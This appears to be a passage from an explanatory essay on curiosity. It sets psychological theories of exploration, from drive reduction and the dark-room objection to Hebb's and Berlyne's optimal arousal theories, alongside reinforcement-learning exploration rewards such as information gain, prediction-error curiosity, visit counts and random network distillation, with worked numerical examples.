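The best-known objection is the dark-room problem. If animals wanted only to avoid surprise, they could find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's recent statement of the objection, which concludes, "There's more to life than that." The blank wall in the five-object example plays the same role as the dark room.

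Defenders of the principle reply that surprise depends on the model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that most agents would be very surprised to be shut in a dark room, because evolution and experience have given them other expectations. Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.01 to being in the dark and 0.5 to being in a lit meadow. The dark room has a surprise of 4.6 and the meadow 0.69, so the animal leaves. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that a bat might stay.

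This answers the objection, but the explanation now depends mostly on what the animal is assumed to expect. An expected state serves the same function as a setpoint, and Keramati and Gutkin propose that their drive and this kind of surprise are the same quantity. Saying that an animal explores because it expects varied surroundings is therefore much like saying that it has a homeostatic drive for stimulation. A programmer who wanted an agent to explore would have to specify that expectation by hand.

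The expectation also can't come entirely from recent experience. An agent that kept updating its model in a dark room would come to expect darkness and have less and less reason to leave. But the monkeys in the light-deprivation experiment worked harder for light after longer periods in the dark.

Another reply changes what the agent minimises. The agent compares possible actions by their expected free energy, which depends on both its preferences and what it could learn. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* describes this as an elegant solution. Expected free energy does give the agent a reason to explore, but the part that rewards learning is a form of information gain, so the exploration no longer comes from avoiding surprise alone.

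Some defenders have suggested that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and other benefits outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent that preferred dark rooms would be just as optimistic, in the sense this reply relies on, when it went into one.

Surprise minimisation is more useful in environments that keep changing unless the agent acts. If a lamp flickers at random until someone switches it off, an agent that minimises surprise will learn to use the switch. This makes it good at keeping its surroundings orderly, which is nearly the opposite of curiosity.

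### Information gain

Information gain is the version of drive reduction that fits curiosity best. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the reward as a constant times the fall in entropy:

information gain = entropy before the observation − entropy after it

Suppose an agent thinks a light is equally likely to be stuck on or to be flashing at random, in which case it is on half the time. The agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1 bit. If the agent sees the light off, it knows the light isn't stuck and gains the full bit. If it sees the light on, the probability that the light is stuck rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the entropy falls to 0.918 bits, and the agent gains only 0.082 bits.

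Before it looks, the agent can calculate how much it should expect to learn. It has a 75% chance of seeing the light on and a 25% chance of seeing it off, so the expected gain is 0.75 × 0.082 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.31 bits. Once the agent knows that the light is random, another look has an expected gain of zero, even though each flash is still unpredictable.

This is close to Hull's principle, with uncertainty in place of hunger. It also matches Berlyne's experiments with quotations, in which greater uncertainty about the author made people more curious. But these experiments can't show whether people want a high level of uncertainty or a large fall in it, because when an answer removes all the uncertainty, the fall equals the starting level.

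The parallel with drive reduction fails when an observation makes the agent less certain. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a key is in the left drawer, and a new clue makes it only 50% sure. Its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1, so a reward equal to the drop in entropy would be −0.53, even though the agent has learned something important.

A common alternative measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved, in either direction. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplies each new probability by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and adds up the results:

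0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits

The same clue now earns a reward of 0.74. *Novelty or Surprise?* connects this measure to a theory of surprise by Itti and Baldi, in which an event is surprising to the extent that it changes an observer's beliefs. An improbable event that changes no beliefs, such as one more picture of television static, isn't surprising in their sense.

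Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, show that the two measures are equal when averaged over the agent's possible observations. An agent that plans by expected information gain will therefore make the same choices with either. The difference affects an agent that learns from the rewards it actually receives, because a reward based on falling entropy would sometimes penalize it for discovering that it was wrong.

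Information gain reached machine learning independently of Hull. Oudeyer and Kaplan's early examples include Fedorov's *Theory of Optimal Experiment* (1972), which is about choosing experiments, and they note that these early works don't describe their methods as motivation. They also warn that calculating information gain can be impractical when an agent, such as a robot with a camera, has a continuous range of things to observe. This difficulty is one reason many programmers turned to simpler rewards.

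### Prediction error in learned features

The simplest way to reward prediction error is to have the agent predict the next image it will see and reward it for every pixel it gets wrong. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) explains why this works badly. An agent watching leaves in a breeze could never predict the position of each leaf, so it would keep watching them indefinitely, even though the leaves do not affect it.

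They wanted the agent to ignore anything that it can't control and that can't affect it. Their method has four steps:

1. A neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights, turns each image into a shorter list of numbers called features.
2. A second network looks at the features before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. Training on this task encourages the features to keep whatever helps identify the action and gives them no reason to record the leaves.
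3. A third network predicts the next features from the current features and the chosen action.
4. The reward is η/2 times the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, where η (eta) is a constant that the programmer chooses.

If the features were the lamp's brightness and the buzzer's loudness from the earlier example, the distance would be 0.5. With η = 1, the reward would be ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

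Pathak and colleagues also wanted the features to include things the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as another driver's car. The training doesn't guarantee this, because the car may not help the network guess what the agent just did. The method also doesn't protect an agent from randomness that its own actions produce.

They tested the method in two video games. In a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms based on *Doom*, the agent got a single point for finding a vest, and the best route from the farthest room took about 350 steps. The curiosity reward let agents reach the goal with far less experience. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that received no reward from the game got through a significant part of the first level. It then explored later levels faster than an agent that started from scratch.

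A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, since the agents might have learned something from it about how to score.

The curious agents outscored agents that acted at random in 75% of the Atari games when they used Pathak's features, and in 70% when they used features from a randomly initialized, untrained network. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere.

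Playing better than chance is a low standard, and in a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than chance. Some of their success probably comes from how the games are designed. In *Breakout*, the player scores by knocking bricks out of a wall, and each missing brick makes the pattern less familiar. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, so an agent that looks for new things will often score points by accident.

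The curious agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. An agent rewarded for low prediction error would have had an incentive to die repeatedly for the same reason.

Pathak and colleagues describe one broad family of curiosity methods as encouraging actions that reduce an agent's error or uncertainty, although their own reward grows with the error. Such a reward can still lead to lower error, because the agent looks for situations it predicts badly, its model learns from them, and the agent moves on as the error falls. If the agent could learn everything at a similar speed, this might look much like drive reduction. But the agent gets its reward for being wrong, before it has learned anything, so random or incomprehensible things can hold its attention.

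They knew that they could instead reward learning progress, the fall in error, but thought that nobody had found a practical way to measure it. They based their choice more on how much computation it required than on psychology.

### Visit counts and random network distillation

A programmer can also reward novelty without asking the agent to predict anything. The agent counts how often it has been in each state and gets a bonus that shrinks with the count, n. One common choice is

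bonus = 1/√n

The first visit to a state earns a bonus of 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The agent always goes to whichever of the five objects it has visited least, so after 25 steps it has visited each one five times. The static has no special attraction as long as the agent counts visits to the television. If it counts each picture separately, almost every picture is new and the bonus never falls.

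Of these rewards, the count bonus is most like Berlyne's early curiosity drive. Novelty arouses that drive, and exposure reduces it. But the count bonus rewards the agent while the drive is high, whereas Berlyne thought the reward came from reducing it.

The usual justification for such bonuses is "optimism in the face of uncertainty", which doesn't involve unpleasant states. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) groups the bonuses under this principle. An agent has little evidence about an action it has rarely tried, and treating the action as better than it looks ensures that the agent tries it and learns how good it is. A person who tries a new restaurant because it might become a favourite follows the same rule.

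Exact counts are of little use in complicated games, where an agent may never see precisely the same screen twice. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues estimated the counts from how familiar each screen looked. Their agent explored 15 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* and reached a best score of 6,600.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler substitute. A target neural network, set up at random and never changed, turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens the agent sees. The agent's bonus is the predictor's error.

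Suppose the target network outputs 0.7 for a room. On the agent's first visit, the predictor might output 0.1, for a squared error of 0.36. After many visits it outputs 0.68, and the error falls to 0.0004. The value 0.7 is arbitrary, but the error shows roughly how much experience the agent has had of rooms like this one. The target's output for a given screen never changes, so randomness can't keep the error high, as it can when an agent predicts what will happen next.

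Burda and colleagues first checked the idea on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit, and found that its error on the other digit fell as the number of examples grew. They then tried the bonus on six Atari games in which points are hard to find. The average scores at the end of training were:

| Game | No bonus | Error in predicting the next screen's features | Random network distillation | Average human |
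|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The result for *Montezuma's Revenge* was a record in 2018, when the previous best average was 3,700. It was also the first to exceed the human average without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal data. One run found all 24 rooms of the first level, completed the level and scored 17,500. Even when the agent received no points, it consistently found more than half the rooms.

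The bonus didn't help in *Pitfall!* or *Solaris*, and in *Private Eye* the score was well below the earlier record of 15,806. Most runs also used nearly two billion frames, which is more than a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

Once the agent had collected the points it knew how to get, it often kept taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues think this may be because such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. An agent that sought only relief would have little reason to return to them.

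The bonus also did not reliably lead the agent to plan ahead. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once. The final room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys by leaving easier doors shut. The agent seldom did this, because opening a nearby door brought points immediately.

### Links to drive theory and more recent work

Of the works that propose these rewards, only Keramati and Gutkin's explicitly builds on Hull. Pathak and colleagues introduce curiosity with the example of a three-year-old playing happily in a playground, and cite the psychologists Ryan and Silvia on intrinsic motivation and curiosity. Burda and colleagues justify random network distillation as a measure of novelty and relate it to statistical methods for estimating uncertainty. Neither design came from drive theory, although both groups' agents may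 behave as if they had a drive.

Some surveys make exploration rewards look closer to drive theory than they are. In *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*, Sun, Qian and Miao (2022) assume that curiosity is a primary drive aroused by stimuli, and cite Berlyne for the idea. They then describe how intrinsic rewards draw agents towards novel states. If curiosity is an unpleasant drive, these rewards encourage agents to arouse it. Their assumptions are consistent only because they also allow curiosity to be pleasant, which optimal arousal theory requires but Hull's theory does not.

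Researchers still disagree about whether to reward an agent for the size of its errors. Several methods, including one that Griesbach and D'Eramo published in 2025, reward large errors in predicting reward, whether things turn out better than the agent expected (a positive error) or worse (a negative error). In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) objects that such an agent may spend a lot of time in unpleasant places, because it is rewarded as much for bad surprises as for good ones.

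Gershman proposes that agents choose goals by the sum of the *signed* errors they expect. Most terms cancel, as in the derivation of the homeostatic reward, leaving the true value of pursuing a goal minus the agent's current estimate of it. If an agent expects 5 from a goal that is really worth 8, the sum is 3. Once it has learned the true value, the sum is 0 and the goal no longer attracts it. Gershman says his framework isn't yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm. Parker and Sheppard's Positive Error Bias algorithm, also from 2025, uses a similar idea.

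In their initial training, language models learn to predict the next word of a text, which means reducing lexical surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. This resembles surprise minimisation, but the model doesn't choose what to read. Barto makes the relevant distinction between learning from surprise, which many learning algorithms do, and being motivated by it.

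Motivation becomes relevant when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, because the model then learns from its own answers. A reward for low surprisal would favour repetitive text that the model can easily predict, the equivalent of staying in a dark room. A reward for high surprisal would favour strings of random characters, the equivalent of watching television static. A reward for information gain would favour attempting problems whose results improve the model's later predictions, but it would be much harder to calculate.

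## Optimal arousal theory: exploration as a search for moderate stimulation

Drive theory has the most trouble explaining why animals and people look for stimulation even when they are already comfortable. Berlyne pointed out that higher animals spend much of their time and energy on curiosity and play, and that people also spend theirs on entertainment, art and science. Hebb mentions a study at McGill University in which Mahut and Havelka gave rats a short, direct path to food and a longer, variable one that involved some searching. The rats very often took the longer path, although the direct one would have relieved their hunger sooner.

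Hebb had seen something similar in a city school. He told about 600 pupils, aged 6 to 15, that they no longer had to do any work. Those who disturbed the others had to go out and play, and those who behaved well were allowed to do more work. Within a day or two all the pupils preferred work to no work, within limits, and they learned more arithmetic than in previous years. The novelty of the arrangement may have helped.

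Optimal arousal theory explains such behaviour by proposing that animals have a preferred level of arousal. Arousal is the general activation of the nervous system, and it ranges from drowsiness to agitation. An animal looks for stimulation when its arousal is below the preferred level, and tries to get away from stimulation or make sense of it when its arousal is above that level.

### The McGill isolation study

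According to Scientific American, Hebb obtained a grant from the Defense Research Board of Canada in 1951 to study the effects of monotonous surroundings. Bexton, Heron and Scott published their results in 1954. In their experiment, students earned $20 a day for doing nothing and kept asking to hear a talk meant for six-year-olds.

Doane (1955) used essentially the same set-up and describes it in detail in *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*. A student lay on a comfortable bed in a small cubicle, where a lamp stayed on day and night. A translucent mask let in light but no shapes. Cotton gloves and long cardboard cuffs limited touch, and the hum of fans and an air conditioner covered most other sounds. The student took off the gloves and cuffs only for meals and toilet visits, and could quit at any time. The students therefore had plenty of light and noise, but almost nothing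 they saw, heard or touched changed.

Some participants lasted six days, according to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, while others gave up after one. Hebb reports that after four or five hours they could no longer follow a train of thought. They looked forward to the experimenters' tests but found them tiring. For a day or more after leaving, they had trouble motivating themselves to study.

The evidence that isolation damages thinking is weaker than these reports suggest. Kubzansky's review in *The Manipulation of Human Behavior* describes McGill tests in which 22 students got worse at tasks such as mental multiplication, number series and anagrams. The decline was consistent, but it wasn't statistically significant on every task. Vernon and Hoffman, who ran similar experiments at Princeton, found that four isolated students got better at memorising lists of adjectives. They later found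 no significant difference between nine isolated students and nine others. Kubzansky tentatively concludes that isolation impairs reasoning more than rote learning.

The study became famous for its hallucinations. One student saw a giant set of false teeth floating down a river on a raft. Of 29 students in the early McGill experiments, 18 could say when their hallucinations began. Doane gives an average of 33 hours, but the times ranged from 9 to 85.

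Doane's other results suggest that the hallucinations depended more on light without patterns than on a low overall level of stimulation, so the brain was probably not just compensating for understimulation. Four students wore the mask without the gloves, cuffs or cubicle, and could talk, walk about and listen to the radio. Two of them still hallucinated, one for the first time during a walk outdoors. Doane also put five hallucinating students in complete darkness, which reduced their stimulation further. Their visions became more vivid for a few minutes and then faded, and in three cases disappeared within two hours.

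The students' interest in dull recordings is better evidence for optimal arousal theory. Besides the children's talk, they repeatedly asked for an old stock-market report. In another McGill experiment that Kubzansky describes, Bexton played 24 students a 90-minute talk in a boring monotone that argued for belief in psychical phenomena. After 20 hours of isolation, their interest in the subject rose more than that of 27 students who were not isolated. Their beliefs also changed more, perhaps because they were confused and easier to persuade.

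The students were also confined and alone, so these findings don't establish that a lack of stimulation made them miserable. In *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, Myers, Murphy and Smith kept people in a dark, quiet cubicle for four days and concluded that the effects depended on many conditions besides isolation.

### Hebb's two functions of a stimulus

The study was a bigger problem for Hebb's own theory than for drive theory. In 1949 he had argued that a living brain is always active and that organised brain activity motivates itself, so psychologists didn't need a separate drive to supply the energy. If he was right, well-fed students in a quiet room should have kept thinking contentedly, but their thinking deteriorated even when they showed no serious emotional disturbance.

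Hebb found an explanation in then-recent work on the brain stem by Moruzzi and Magoun. Signals from the senses reach the cortex, the brain's outer layer, by two routes. The direct route quickly carries specific information, such as the position of a doorway. The indirect route passes through a tangle of fibres in the brain stem, which mixes the signals together and spreads them over wide areas of the cortex. The mixed signals no longer carry specific information, but they keep the cortex active enough to use what arrives by the direct route. An animal with extensive damage to the indirect route stays in a coma.

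A stimulus has a cue function, which guides behaviour, and an arousal function, which makes that guidance possible. Hebb identified arousal with drive, since both energise behaviour without steering it. But he changed Hull's rule that reward comes from reducing drive. When arousal is low, an increase strengthens ongoing cortical activity, so the animal tends to repeat the response that brought the increase. When arousal is already high, a further increase triggers irrelevant responses that interfere with the useful one, and a decrease becomes rewarding.

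Optimal arousal theory can explain why a rat enters a new maze. In the earlier example, the rat's drive was 1 in a familiar place, jumped to 5 in the maze and fell to 2 after some exploring. Suppose that these numbers measure arousal instead, and that the best level is 4. Entering the maze takes the rat from 3 below the best level to 1 above it, a gain of 2. Under drive reduction, the same step was a loss of 4. As the maze becomes familiar, the rat's arousal falls through 4 to 2, which gives it a reason to look for something new.

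The same rule covers people who enjoy being a little frightened or frustrated. Hebb was struck by how hard people work to create difficulties for themselves in games such as bridge and golf. As an example of excessive arousal, he cited Tyhurst's research on fires and floods, in which only 12 to 25% of people responded intelligently and at least three-quarters were clearly impaired. However, nobody measured their arousal, and people in a burning building may also act badly because they lack information.

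Hebb admitted that not every mild threat or puzzle is attractive and that psychologists still had to work out what determines which ones are. His account of reward explains why an animal would keep doing something that raises its arousal from a low level, but not why the experience should feel good.

### What Yerkes and Dodson tested

Hebb credited the idea of an optimal level to the psychologist Harold Schlosberg. Later writers usually cite a much older experiment on mice, the source of the Yerkes–Dodson law. According to the textbook version of the law, performance is best at a moderate level of arousal, and the best level is lower for harder tasks.

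In *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, Yerkes and Dodson (1908) trained 40 mice to choose a white passage over a black one by giving them an electric shock whenever they started to enter the black one. Each mouse had ten trials every morning until it made no mistakes for three days in a row. Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of the shock and made the passages easier or harder to tell apart by changing how much light entered them, but they didn't measure arousal.

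| Difficulty | Shock strengths tried | Mice at each strength | Strength that gave the fastest learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 4 | 420 units, the strongest |
| Medium | 3 | 4 | About 300 units, the middle one |
| Hard | 4 | 2 | 195 units, the second weakest |

Yerkes and Dodson had expected stronger shocks to speed up learning until the shocks became harmful. This was roughly true in the easy task, where they found no optimum below the strongest shock they were willing to use. In the medium task, mice given the middle shock needed about 80 trials to learn the habit, while only one mouse in four given the weakest shock had learned it after 200. Mice given strong shocks chose just as quickly as the others but less carefully.

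These results give some support to Hebb's claim about guidance. A strong motive can make an animal careless, and carelessness does more harm when the choice is difficult. However, each result in the hard task comes from only two mice. Yerkes and Dodson also admitted that three shock strengths might not have been enough to find the best one in the medium task.

The experiment doesn't support his claim about reward. The mice learned fastest with a moderate shock, but all of them were trying to avoid it. To test whether animals prefer moderate stimulation, an experiment has to let them choose how much they get.

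### Dember and Earl's pacer

William Dember and Robert Earl proposed a theory of such choices in *Analysis of Exploratory, Manipulatory, and Curiosity Behaviors* (1957). In their theory, a stimulus has a certain complexity for a particular animal, and the animal has a level of complexity that it is used to and can handle comfortably. The animal is attracted to stimuli slightly above that level, which Dember and Earl called pacers. As it explores a pacer, its own level rises, and a more complex stimulus becomes the next pacer.

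Suppose a rat can look at patterns with complexities from 1 to 5 and is used to 2. Pattern 3 is its pacer, while pattern 5 is too complex to hold its attention. Once the rat has mastered pattern 3, pattern 4 becomes the pacer. Given the five objects, an agent that followed this rule would start with the puzzle and turn to the hard book only after the puzzle had prepared it.

Experimenters can test the theory without knowing each animal's preferred level of complexity in advance. They usually don't know this level, which makes an animal's choices hard to predict under most theories with an optimum. But if experience only ever raises the level, any change in preference should be towards greater complexity.

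Dember, Earl and Paradise tested it in the same year with a runway in the shape of a figure eight. In one comparison, one loop had horizontal stripes on its walls and the other had vertical stripes. The vertical stripes were more complex for a running rat because it passed alternating black and white, while the horizontal stripes looked the same all the way along. Each rat could divide its time freely between the loops. The experimenters noted which loop it preferred in the first session and whether its preference had changed by the next. Nearly all the rats that changed switched their preference to the more complex loop.

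A preference for novelty alone can't easily explain this. If rats simply tired of the loop they knew best, those that began with the vertical stripes should have moved to the horizontal ones about as readily as the others moved the opposite way. Someone defending the novelty explanation could say that the vertical stripes took longer to become familiar, but they would come close to admitting that complexity matters.

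Rats raised with very little stimulation fit the theory less well. It predicts that they will prefer simple surroundings because they are used to low complexity. *Visual stimulus complexity and food vs. food alone as rewards for rats* cites a 1963 report by Sackett, Lee and Treat in which such rats, tested as adults, went to food in a compartment with a checkerboard pattern but not to food in a plainer one. Normally raised rats went to the food in either compartment. The deprived rats behaved more as if they had a large unmet need for stimulation, as the homeostatic version of the exploratory drive predicts.

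Complexity may also attract animals for reasons unrelated to arousal. *The rat's long-term preference for complexity in its environment* (Denny, 1975) found that rats housed alone strongly preferred a complex compartment in daytime conditions but spent much of their time there resting. Denny concluded that the compartment probably sheltered and calmed them. An experimenter who recorded only where the rats went could have mistaken this preference for a search for excitement.

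Dember and Earl's theory defines the optimal level in terms of complexity, so it doesn't need arousal. This makes it easier to turn into a program than Hebb's theory, which depends on the state of an animal's nervous system.

### How Berlyne changed his mind

Berlyne moved from drive theory to something close to Hebb's position. In *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity* (1960), he gave up the idea that curiosity is a drive aroused only by novel things. He proposed instead that each animal has, at any given time, a best level of arousal *potential*, and that too much or too little is unpleasant. Arousal potential is the power of a stimulus to raise arousal, and it depends on collative variables such as novelty and complexity as well as on properties such as loudness.

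Berlyne's theory resembles Hebb's, but Berlyne thought that a dull environment *raises* arousal. On his account, a moderate flow of stimulation helps the cortex control the brain-stem arousal system, and monotony weakens that control. A bored person is therefore agitated rather than drowsy, and looks for stimulation to calm down. Reward is still a fall in arousal, as Hull's principle requires, and boredom is another unpleasant state to escape.

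Hebb and Berlyne agreed that bored animals look for stimulation but disagreed about how aroused those animals are. The few studies that measured bored people's arousal over the next two decades didn't settle the disagreement. Boredom can make people either restless or drowsy, and the studies gave inconsistent results.

Thrill-seeking was hard to explain with Berlyne's 1960 theory, because people on a roller coaster pay to have their arousal raised. He proposed that they seek an "arousal jag", a brief rise in arousal, for the relief that quickly follows. But if only the relief is pleasant, people should dislike the ride and enjoy getting off. A follower of his earlier theory could explain rats' exploration of new mazes in the same way, with the same weakness.

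In the late 1960s Berlyne accepted that a moderate rise in arousal can be pleasant in itself. He set out the mature theory in *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971), which drew on experiments in which animals worked to receive electrical stimulation in some parts of the brain and to avoid it in others. He proposed that the brain has separate systems for reward and aversion, and that both respond more strongly as arousal potential increases. The reward system starts to respond at a lower level of arousal potential, but the aversion system eventually overtakes it.

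The difference between the two responses gives the Wundt curve, named after the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who in 1874 drew a similar curve for how pleasant a sensation is at different intensities. A stimulus with almost no arousal potential leaves a person indifferent. As arousal potential rises, the stimulus becomes more pleasant up to a peak, then less pleasant as aversion catches up. Beyond the point where the two responses are equal, it is unpleasant. A melody with a few surprises might be near the peak, and a rapid series of unrelated notes well past it.

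Berlyne kept drive reduction in his theory as one of two sources of reward. He thought that a third system could produce pleasure by suppressing aversion, so a person could enjoy either a moderate rise in arousal or a drop from an uncomfortably high level.

The Wundt curve and Hebb's curve have similar shapes, but Hebb's horizontal axis is the animal's level of arousal, while the Wundt curve's is the stimulus's arousal potential. The Wundt curve also starts at indifference, whereas Hebb's starts at discomfort. The Wundt curve explains why people have no interest in looking at a blank wall, but on its own it doesn't explain why the McGill students came to find the lack of stimulation unbearable.

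The inverted U also depends on which response researchers measure. *Berlyne Revisited* found one between the complexity of music and its rated beauty, but not between complexity and how pleasant listeners found the music or how much they liked it.

### One regulator for two kinds of exploration

Drive theorists needed separate drives for specific and diversive exploration. Optimal arousal theory can explain both with one regulator, much as a single thermostat can switch on either the heating or the cooling.

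In Hebb's version, a dull room leaves an animal's arousal too low, so it looks for stimulation of any kind (diversive exploration). If it then meets something puzzling enough to push its arousal above the preferred level, it can lower its arousal by finding out what the thing is (specific exploration). As the thing becomes familiar, arousal keeps falling until the animal is bored again. The theory therefore predicts a cycle in which the animal both creates and removes its own uncertainty, whereas drive theory explained only the removal.

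The same account can include fear. Darwin's monkeys, which were frightened of the snake in the paper bag but kept peeping at it, may have been regulating their arousal. A brief look was exciting, a longer one would have been terrifying, and stepping back let their arousal fall. The theory also predicts that an animal's response to the same object should depend on its current level of arousal. A bored monkey should approach the bag sooner than one that has just escaped from a fight, and an experimenter could test this by inducing the two states beforehand.

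Regulating arousal does not easily explain why curiosity seeks particular information, though. A reader who wonders who wrote a poem wants the poet's name. If the only problem were too much arousal, anything calming, such as a warm bath, would satisfy them equally well. Hebb could answer that the cue function directs the search while arousal supplies the energy, but arousal would then explain only how eagerly the reader searches, not why only the name will satisfy them. To explain specific exploration, the theory also needs an account of missing information.

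### The trouble with measuring arousal

The thermostat comparison assumes that arousal, like temperature, is one quantity. If it is, its bodily signs should rise and fall together, but they often don't. The psychophysiologist John Lacey found that when people paid attention to lights or sounds, their skin conducted electricity better, which usually indicates higher arousal, while their hearts slowed, which usually indicates lower arousal. When they did mental arithmetic, skin conductance and heart rate both rose.

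Drugs can separate the signs of arousal even further. In 1952 Abraham Wikler gave dogs atropine and recorded brain waves typical of sleep while the dogs were awake and active. In dreaming sleep, by contrast, brain waves are close to those of waking while the body is almost limp.

These results matter most for the behaviour that the theory is supposed to explain. When a person looks attentively at something new, their heart slows and their skin becomes more conductive. Their arousal has therefore fallen as measured by heart rate but risen as measured by skin conductance, so a researcher could place them on either side of the optimum. Hebb had warned that the arousal system might consist of several subsystems and that arousal would probably turn out to vary in quality as well as quantity.

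He also suggested avoiding the problem by setting the physiology aside and keeping the behavioural claim that mild stimulation attracts and strong stimulation repels. The theory then no longer depends on any bodily measure, but it becomes circular, like a curiosity drive that researchers infer only from exploration.

### Fitting the optimum to the result

Even with a perfect measure of arousal, a theorist who can choose the optimum after seeing the results can explain almost any of them. Suppose that people rate a simple, a moderate and a complex pattern. If they like the moderate one best, the result fits the theory. If they like the complex one best, the theorist can say that their optimum is higher than expected, and if they like the simple one best, that it is lower. The results would contradict a curve with a single peak only if people liked both the simple and the complex pattern better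 than the moderate one.

Research on isolation shows how easily this happens. Kubzansky describes a study in which four volunteers each spent four hours in a soundproofed chamber. The two whom the researchers had classed as "schizoid personalities" were comfortable and willing to stay longer, while the two "fairly well integrated" ones were anxious and wanted to leave. In another study, most of 12 patients with schizophrenia tolerated up to two hours of isolation well, and their hallucinations generally became less intense. A supporter of optimal arousal theory could say that the people who tolerated isolation well were normally overstimulated and welcomed the rest. That may be true, but if they had panicked, the supporter could have said that they needed more stimulation than most people.

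Theorists can avoid this by making predictions in advance. They can measure a person's preferred level in one task and use it to predict choices in another, or raise someone's arousal and predict that they will then choose something simpler. Dember and Earl's rule that preferences shift only towards greater complexity is stricter, because a single well-established shift towards simplicity would count against it.

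### Reversal theory

Michael Apter and Ken Smith, who developed reversal theory in the 1970s, argued that the single peak is a mistake. They observed that people call high arousal either "excitement" or "anxiety", and low arousal either "relaxation" or "boredom", depending on their state of mind. In what they called the telic state, a person is concerned with a serious goal, and finds low arousal relaxing and high arousal unpleasant, as anxiety. In the paratelic state, a person is doing something for its own sake, and finds high arousal exciting and low arousal boring.

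On this view, people prefer low arousal in one state and high arousal in another, and moderate arousal is only moderately pleasant in either. They switch between the states quite suddenly. A parachutist may go from terror to elation as soon as the parachute opens, while their heart is still racing. Hebb's theory implies that the parachutist should feel elated only after their arousal has come down, unless the optimum itself has suddenly shifted. The McGill students may have switched in the opposite direction, enjoying lying still as a rest for the first few hours and then experiencing the same low arousal as boredom.

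Reversal theory gains this flexibility by adding another hidden variable, the person's current state. If researchers identify that state by asking whether the person is enjoying themselves, the theory can fit even more results than optimal arousal theory, which it was meant to replace. For example, it can fit a preference for both extremes of arousal, which a single peak rules out. Apter and his colleagues therefore developed questionnaires about how serious-minded or playful people are. Animals can't answer questionnaires, so the theory is much harder to test on rats, whose exploration started the debate.

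## Exploration rewards that favour moderate novelty or difficulty

Optimal arousal theory suggests rewarding an agent for moderate stimulation, but a programmer still has to decide what to measure and how much of it is moderate. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, complained that psychologists' accounts of intrinsic motivation were "not operational and even sometimes inconsistent". In a follow-up paper, Oudeyer and Kaplan turned the idea of an intermediate optimum into a formula, with prediction error as the measure of novelty:

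reward = C₁ × exp(−C₂ × (error − target)²)

Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x. The reward is highest, at C₁, when the error equals the target, and it falls off equally on both sides. C₂ controls how quickly it falls. With a target of 0.5, C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 10, a first visit to each of the five objects earns these rewards:

| Object | Error | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0.08 |
| Puzzle | 0.5 | 1.00 |
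| Hard book | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Random light | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Television static | 1.0 | 0.08 |

This agent has no reason to stay at the wall, which trapped the agent rewarded for low error, or at the static, which trapped the agent rewarded for high error. Without the light, it would sensibly solve the puzzle and then read the book, whose reward would climb from 0.20 to 1.00 as the agent's error on it fell to 0.5. The target error stays the same, but learning brings the agent's error on new things closer to it, much as Dember and Earl expected an animal's pacer to become more complex with experience.

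The light's error, however, is always 0.5, so the agent earns the maximum reward every time it visits the light. The puzzle's reward drops to 0.90 after one visit because the agent has begun to learn it. The agent therefore moves to the light and stays there, leaving most of the puzzle unsolved.

A target of 0.3 works slightly better. The puzzle then gives at least as much reward as the light on all five visits, so the agent can solve it first. But the agent still goes to the light afterwards, because nine visits to the light would give a total reward of 6.03, compared with 4.87 for the book.

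### One target for every situation

Oudeyer and Kaplan's own objection was that the engineer has to choose the target by intuition. This choice greatly affects the agent's behaviour. With a target of 0.1, the agent would stay at the wall, which would earn 0.90 per visit, while a target of 0.9 would keep it at a book it couldn't read.

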